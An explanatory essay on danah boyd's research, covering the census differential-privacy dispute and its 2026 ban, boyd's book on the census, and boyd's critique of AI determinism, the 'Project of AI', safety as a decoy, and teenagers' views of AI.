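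Noise can also turn a count of zero into minus one. In this example, that would happen to about 27% of blocks with no Asian residents. Replacing the negative numbers with zeros removes the errors that would have balanced the positive ones, so a thousand of these blocks would be recorded as having about 425 Asian residents in total. The bureau's actual system was far more complicated, but this kind of adjustment caused much of the trouble that followed.

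### Why the noise caused a fight

boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, drew on four years of boyd's fieldwork, including 47 interviews about the dispute. Jayshree Sarathy, then at Harvard, had worked on open-source software for differential privacy. They found that the bureau's scientists regarded the change as an upgrade. The bureau had been altering census data since 1990, partly by swapping unusual households with others nearby. It could not publish the details of swapping without weakening the protection, so nobody outside could measure the distortion. Differential privacy has no such problem, and Gong (2022), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, counts this openness as a distinct advantage.

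In 2018 the bureau announced the plan and asked data users which statistics they needed, and they said all of them. Many had never known that the bureau altered its data at all, and felt that it was now disparaging figures it had long asked them to trust. When the bureau released test data, users compared it with the published 2010 census, which already contained swapped households. The bureau's scientists could compare it with the confidential file instead, so the two sides used different baselines.

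The bureau had also decided that the output must look like records of real people, with no negative or fractional counts. That suited its other software and meant that lawyers and judges would not have to deal with strange numbers. But removing those counts introduced bias, and to limit the damage the bureau chose a larger ε than most people had expected. Experts in differential privacy, the bureau's most likely defenders, asked for the noisy figures from before this step. They did not get them, so they could not fully endorse the system.

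boyd and Sarathy trace all this to what they call a statistical imaginary, the shared picture of the census as a plain, objective count. Officials depend on that picture for their authority, and differential privacy requires them to admit that the count is uncertain. Better explanations would not be enough, they argue, until the public picture of the census has room for uncertainty.

One of the research teams they criticized disagreed. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) pointed out that swapping never changed the number of people, or of adults, in a block. For those totals, the published 2010 figures matched the bureau's confidential file, so comparing them with the test data was fair. The new method did change block totals, which mattered because electoral districts have to be nearly equal in population. They estimated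 that the noise could multiply the permitted differences between districts by five or more. In the April 2021 test data, the errors were also larger in racially diverse areas.

Kenny and colleagues have the stronger argument on block totals. Their argument is weaker for figures on race, which swapping did distort, and the bureau changed its system after the April test, partly because of their work. They are also right that misunderstanding cannot explain the whole dispute, since people who fully understand the noise can still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for privacy. boyd and Sarathy do not deny this, but their account makes it easy to forget. boyd was not neutral either, having written in an explainer for Data & Society (2019) that the move away from swapping should reassure data users because it guaranteed a defined measure of confidentiality.

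The Trump administration ended the argument on June 4, 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all new Census Bureau statistics. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so data users who preferred that older method did not get it back. The bureau can now protect privacy only by publishing less detail, such as age ranges instead of exact ages, or by withholding figures. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects most political mapmakers to find such data unusable, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The policy's stated aim is accuracy, but for a small block, a broad range may be less informative than a slightly wrong number.

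### *Data Are Made, Not Found*

boyd's book on the census came out in September 2026. By then boyd had been a distinguished visiting professor at Georgetown University, a post that Reimagining the Internet's *danah boyd on freaks, geeks, queers, and lying to the US Census* mentions, and in 2025 had become Geri Gay Professor of Communication at Cornell.

*Data Are Made, Not Found* covers much more than the privacy dispute. According to Chicago Reference, boyd observed and interviewed hundreds of civil servants as they tried to finish the 2020 count during a pandemic, while politicians squeezed the budget and interfered with the schedule. boyd calls this "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower and pile them on top. *1 month until new book!* (boyd, 2026) summarizes the book's main argument that high-stakes data get their legitimacy from the social fabric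 around them and not from "any inherent property of the data".

This account of how people come to trust numbers fits the fieldwork well. Data users had trusted the 2010 figures because they trusted the bureau, and lost faith when it explained the flaws. But the properties of the data matter too. Kenny and colleagues objected to the loss of exact block totals, which goodwill toward the bureau would not have restored. boyd calls the book a "love letter to civil servants", so readers can expect it to favor the people who gave boyd access.

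The book's early reception has been friendly, though much of it comes from people who already care about the census. boyd reported in *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI* that the book was shortlisted for the 2026 J. Anthony Lukas Work-in-Progress Award. In October, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab held a panel with boyd, Sarathy and Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) includes the transcript and lists changes the government was considering for 2030, including a citizenship question and counting noncitizens as nonresidents. The bureau plans to release its first test data under the noise ban in mid-2027, when data users will be able to see how much detail they have lost.

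## What does boyd argue about AI and AI safety?

boyd was already thinking about AI when the census project began in 2016, because AI systems need data. But few people wanted to hear about the census, boyd told Doyuran. They wanted "a hot take" on the latest technology. boyd has mostly declined to give one, and has argued since 2023 that nobody knows what AI will do to society, and that people who claim to know, whether hopeful or frightened, make other futures harder to reach.

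### The case against inevitability

boyd returned from a three-month sabbatical, spent mostly offline, to find people predicting that AI would cure cancer or destroy democracy. In the blog post *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2023), boyd reduced determinism to "if x, then y", which makes someone who says social media will destroy democracy as much a determinist as someone who says it will connect the world. Critics have their own reasons to talk this way, because funders like it and it makes for good opinion pieces.

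boyd does not think that all futures are equally likely. A new technology shifts the odds, and how far it shifts them depends on the setting. The first bridge between two cities changes much more than a bridge to nowhere. Chemotherapy helps some patients more than others, so a good doctor treats, checks the result and adjusts. boyd wanted people to handle AI in the same way, and complained that those who predicted upheaval in one industry after another had built hardly any means of seeing whether it happened.

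In the post, boyd is fairly kind to technologists' daydreams. Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA, use the word "projectory" for a story that extends a team's present work into the future as if the route were fixed. Such stories help people work together when money and results are uncertain, but boyd thinks they become dangerous when nothing checks them. At NASA, tight budgets and political pressure act as checks. AI companies had little to restrain them except their reputations, so their opponents attacked those reputations with dark projectories of their own.

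In November 2024, boyd gave a talk on AI in Edinburgh called "Here Be Dragons", after the warning that mapmakers supposedly wrote on unexplored waters. boyd told Doyuran afterwards that many academics, "dear friends even", had accepted the idea of inevitability as much as the technology industry had. For example, a professor who writes that AI is bound to ruin education shares the industry's belief that the change is inevitable, and disagrees only about whether it is good.

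boyd's usual counterexample is the bicycle. Early designers disagreed about the size of the wheels and where the rider should sit, and today's standard design won through a struggle between competing groups. Sociologists of technology call the unsettled period "interpretive flexibility" and its end "closure". In *We Need an Interventionist Mindset* (2025), a talk to a policy audience, boyd argued that AI was still in the unsettled period and that companies and investors wanted closure on their own terms. A law that promises to solve a problem for good can help them get it. boyd would have lawmakers try interventions instead, meaning measures that they evaluate and then revise.

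The bicycle example shows that a technology could have turned out differently, but only within limits, since a bicycle still has to balance. The argument also applies to fewer people than boyd suggests. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is not a determinist by boyd's definition, because that researcher is thinking in probabilities, as boyd recommends.

### The Project of AI and its decoys

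By 2026, boyd was paying more attention to who profits from such predictions. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) wrote *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* for researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing, the same community that the abstraction traps addressed. Vertesi is a sociologist at Princeton, and the other co-authors are Alex Taylor of the University of Edinburgh and Benjamin Shestakofsky of Cornell. The paper distinguishes AI systems from what it calls the Project of AI, the financial and political effort behind them.

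Their theory of power comes largely from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. Castells argued that the most powerful people are those who can arrange networks of people, money and communication to suit themselves. Vertesi and colleagues see this kind of power in AI, where chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers invest in one another and trade access to chips and data centers. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are both partners and rivals. After the pandemic, technology investors had a great deal of cash but had been disappointed by cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and ChatGPT gave them a new place to invest. In their view, removing one chief executive or fixing one model changes little, because the others in the network rearrange it.

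A decoy is a debate that seems to hold AI companies to account but draws attention away from this network. Companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others by accident. The paper names five decoys.

The "ontological decoy" is the argument over what AI really is. In 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups found that they had to present their work as a contribution to AI or a criticism of it to get money. Funders also changed their priorities because they feared being left behind. The vagueness of the term "AI" helped all of them. Scholars who tried to define it more precisely did not change where the money went.

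The inevitability decoy makes the future seem settled. For example, supporters of a race between world powers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks, often compare it with the Manhattan Project. They leave out the nuclear scientists' guilt and their later work against proliferation. Vertesi and colleagues also see this decoy in projects that consult affected communities about an AI system's design. The people consulted may make the system less biased, but they also help to create it, and control over funding doesn't change.

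The disruption decoy is the debate over how AI will change work and how many jobs it will destroy. The paper argues that companies, meanwhile, use AI as an excuse for ordinary restructuring and move work to countries where regulators cannot easily follow it. Vertesi and colleagues compare studying only how workers use an AI tool to "cataloging the proverbial deck chairs on the Titanic". The comparison is a little unfair, because looking closely at what the tool can do is one way to find out whether AI was the real reason for a layoff.

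The example of the regulatory decoy is Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who asked US senators in May 2023 to create an agency that would license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues compare him with the railroad tycoons, who learned that laws they helped write could keep out newcomers. Altman later went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to American AI. In the 2023 blog post, boyd described AI developers as begging for regulation "from a seemingly sincere place", but by June 2025 boyd was telling the podcast AI for All Tomorrows that they were following a playbook from the 1880s.

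However, Altman's motives do not determine whether licensing is a good idea. A license requirement can both keep out start-ups and stop dangerous releases, and which effect is larger depends on its terms.

The paper also criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which often lets companies assess the risks of their own systems. Its co-authors prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant "gatekeeper" companies deal with others, though they note that the EU wants its own AI industry. They suggest higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to loopholes that let investors hoard wealth. They cover these proposals in one sentence and don't specify tax rates or explain how to stop the same companies from shaping tax and antitrust law.

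In the closing pages, Vertesi and colleagues propose a research program. They want scholars to study the physical sites where companies assemble AI, examine how investors and boards steer technical work, and follow data, workers and capital across borders. They also warn against letting any one discipline claim to have the solution.

boyd is not hostile to the technology itself. On the podcast, boyd said that people used chatbots mainly as a better search engine, because Google had filled up with junk, and spoke warmly of tired parents who ask one for a bedtime story. Filmmakers and biomedical scientists were using AI to get past points where they were stuck, and boyd hoped for more of that. But boyd's first hope was for checks on capital.

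### Existential risk and the safety decoy

In a 2023 passage reproduced in *AI and work socialisation*, boyd worried that the pursuit of efficiency would turn AI against workers, but was "not worried about the coming dawn of the Terminator". The safety decoy develops this into an argument about why people talk about the Terminator at all.

According to Vertesi and colleagues, AI safety usually means making systems reliable, preventing harm and building in broad social values. They say that many of the people behind the Project of AI have tied the term to existential risk, the possibility that a superintelligent AI destroys humanity, an idea they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This helps the companies, because if such an AI is inevitable, it seems best for careful people to build it, and the companies can present themselves as those people. Most of Anthropic's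 leaders had left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting existential risk, and a reputation for safety then helped companies stand out to investors.

The word "safety" also reassures the public, and companies can use it to mean different things to different audiences. Early in 2026, Anthropic publicized its refusal to take humans out of weapons decisions, while Altman promised that the US Department of War would respect OpenAI's safety principles. Meanwhile, the paper argues, companies keep releasing tools without effective guardrails, and the harm falls on people who are already vulnerable.

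Vertesi and colleagues want safety to include who has power over a system and who is worse off because of it. They say safety always depends on organizations, including their culture and how much money they have. In a 2025 talk, boyd gave the example of keeping a "human in the loop", a person who can overrule the AI, which many people propose as a safeguard. boyd argued that this person often has little real power and is there to take the blame, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

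The exception in the talk was Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese knocked out its engines, saving all 155 people on board. Air traffic controllers wanted him to glide to an airport in New Jersey, but he judged that he would not make it. Unlike most pilots, he had a lot of practice at flying without autopilot. The story supports boyd's point that human oversight needs skill and authority, but not boyd's suggestion that decades of automation have made aviation break down. Airline travel is far safer than it was in the 1970s.

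Vertesi and colleagues give good reasons to think that talk of existential risk can serve AI companies. Someone who fears extinction could accept those reasons and still ask why the fear is a decoy. Talk that serves companies doesn't necessarily distract people from other problems, and the risk could be real even if the talk does both.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's other harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a headline, so they cannot show how funders and lawmakers divide their time over several years, which Vertesi and colleagues do not measure either.

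The paper also objects that the job of managing existential risk has fallen to the people who will suffer least from AI. That complaint is fair when applied to lost jobs or pollution, but it makes no sense for extinction, which would kill executives too. Also, not everyone who fears extinction wants AI companies to build AGI carefully. Yudkowsky wants an international halt, which would ruin their business.

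The theory is hard to test because it can explain opposite behavior. According to the theory, companies protect their power when they oppose regulation and shape regulation to their advantage when they ask for it. Even critics add to AI's momentum by arguing about it. The paper acknowledges that rivals such as DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose 2025 model unsettled American firms, may disrupt the network, but adds that the network may absorb such challenges.

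Anthropic's position on weapons ought to be a useful test of the theory that safety talk serves the company, because the position harmed it. After the government refused any restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. If the theory were right, one would expect Anthropic to drop the position once it did that much harm. A defender of the theory could reply that defiance attracts customers and staff, but if both giving in and holding out confirm the theory, then neither is evidence for it.

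The theory would be easier to test if it made predictions about money. If safety campaigns are decoys, AI companies should find it no harder to raise capital after a campaign, and safety rules should burden small developers more than large ones.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized a statement about Anthropic on November 18, 2026. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic had filed to go public about three weeks before the statement.

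Vertesi and colleagues could call this a decoy. Saying that one company is not safe suggests that another might be, and investors who lose faith in Anthropic can put their money into a rival. But in their account, existential risk helps companies claim that they are the right people to manage the danger, which the statement contradicts. The statement also came just as Anthropic was preparing to ask the public for money. The paper's point about networks will look right if investors merely move to other AI companies, but if the whole industry finds it harder to raise money, it will be difficult to keep calling this concern a decoy.

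boyd's own summary of the paper is too sweeping. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (2026), boyd wrote that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". Yet an outsider who suspects that a company has misdescribed its model has to test the model. boyd seemed to think so in 2023, when the post on determinism asked how to build protocols for assessing new AI models.

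### What teenagers think of AI

After years of avoiding new research on young people and technology, boyd has returned to it. In February 2026, boyd described early focus groups from a project on youth, mental health and technology sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health. Some of the young people saw AI as another way adults were trying to destroy their future.

On June 15, boyd gave a lecture in Oxford for the Oxford Internet Institute's 25th anniversary. In the abstract, *OII 25th Anniversary Public Lecture. Dreaming of a Networked World* (2026), boyd admits to having been naive about the internet, along with others, because they watched what young people, hobbyists and activists did with it and overlooked how the rich and powerful were limiting what it could become. This criticism applies to boyd's own early fieldwork as well as to other people's work, and it helps to explain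 boyd's turn to political economy. In the second half of the lecture, boyd presented new data on teenagers' attitudes to AI from Michele Ybarra's team, Project Vibes, and later called the results "a doozy".

Focus groups cannot show how common such a view is, and national surveys suggest that many teenagers are more hopeful. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more American teenagers expected AI to be good for them than bad. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and nearly four in ten expected AI to improve their lives over the next two decades (Courthouse News Service, *Survey*, 2026).

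Attitudes look more negative in Fortune (2026), which reported that only 22% of Generation Z, which includes many people in their twenties, were excited about AI, while the share who were angry about it had risen nine points to 31%. Fortune also concluded that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones, but it based this on people who don't use AI. Among these non-users, 57% of Generation Z were not open to adopting it, against 32% of baby boomers. Young people who avoid AI are probably an unusual group, since Common Sense Media (2026) found in a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 that 86% used it, nearly a quarter of them every day.

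Teenagers' high use of AI is consistent with what boyd heard in the focus groups. A teenager can rely on a chatbot for homework and still expect AI to take the job they are studying for.
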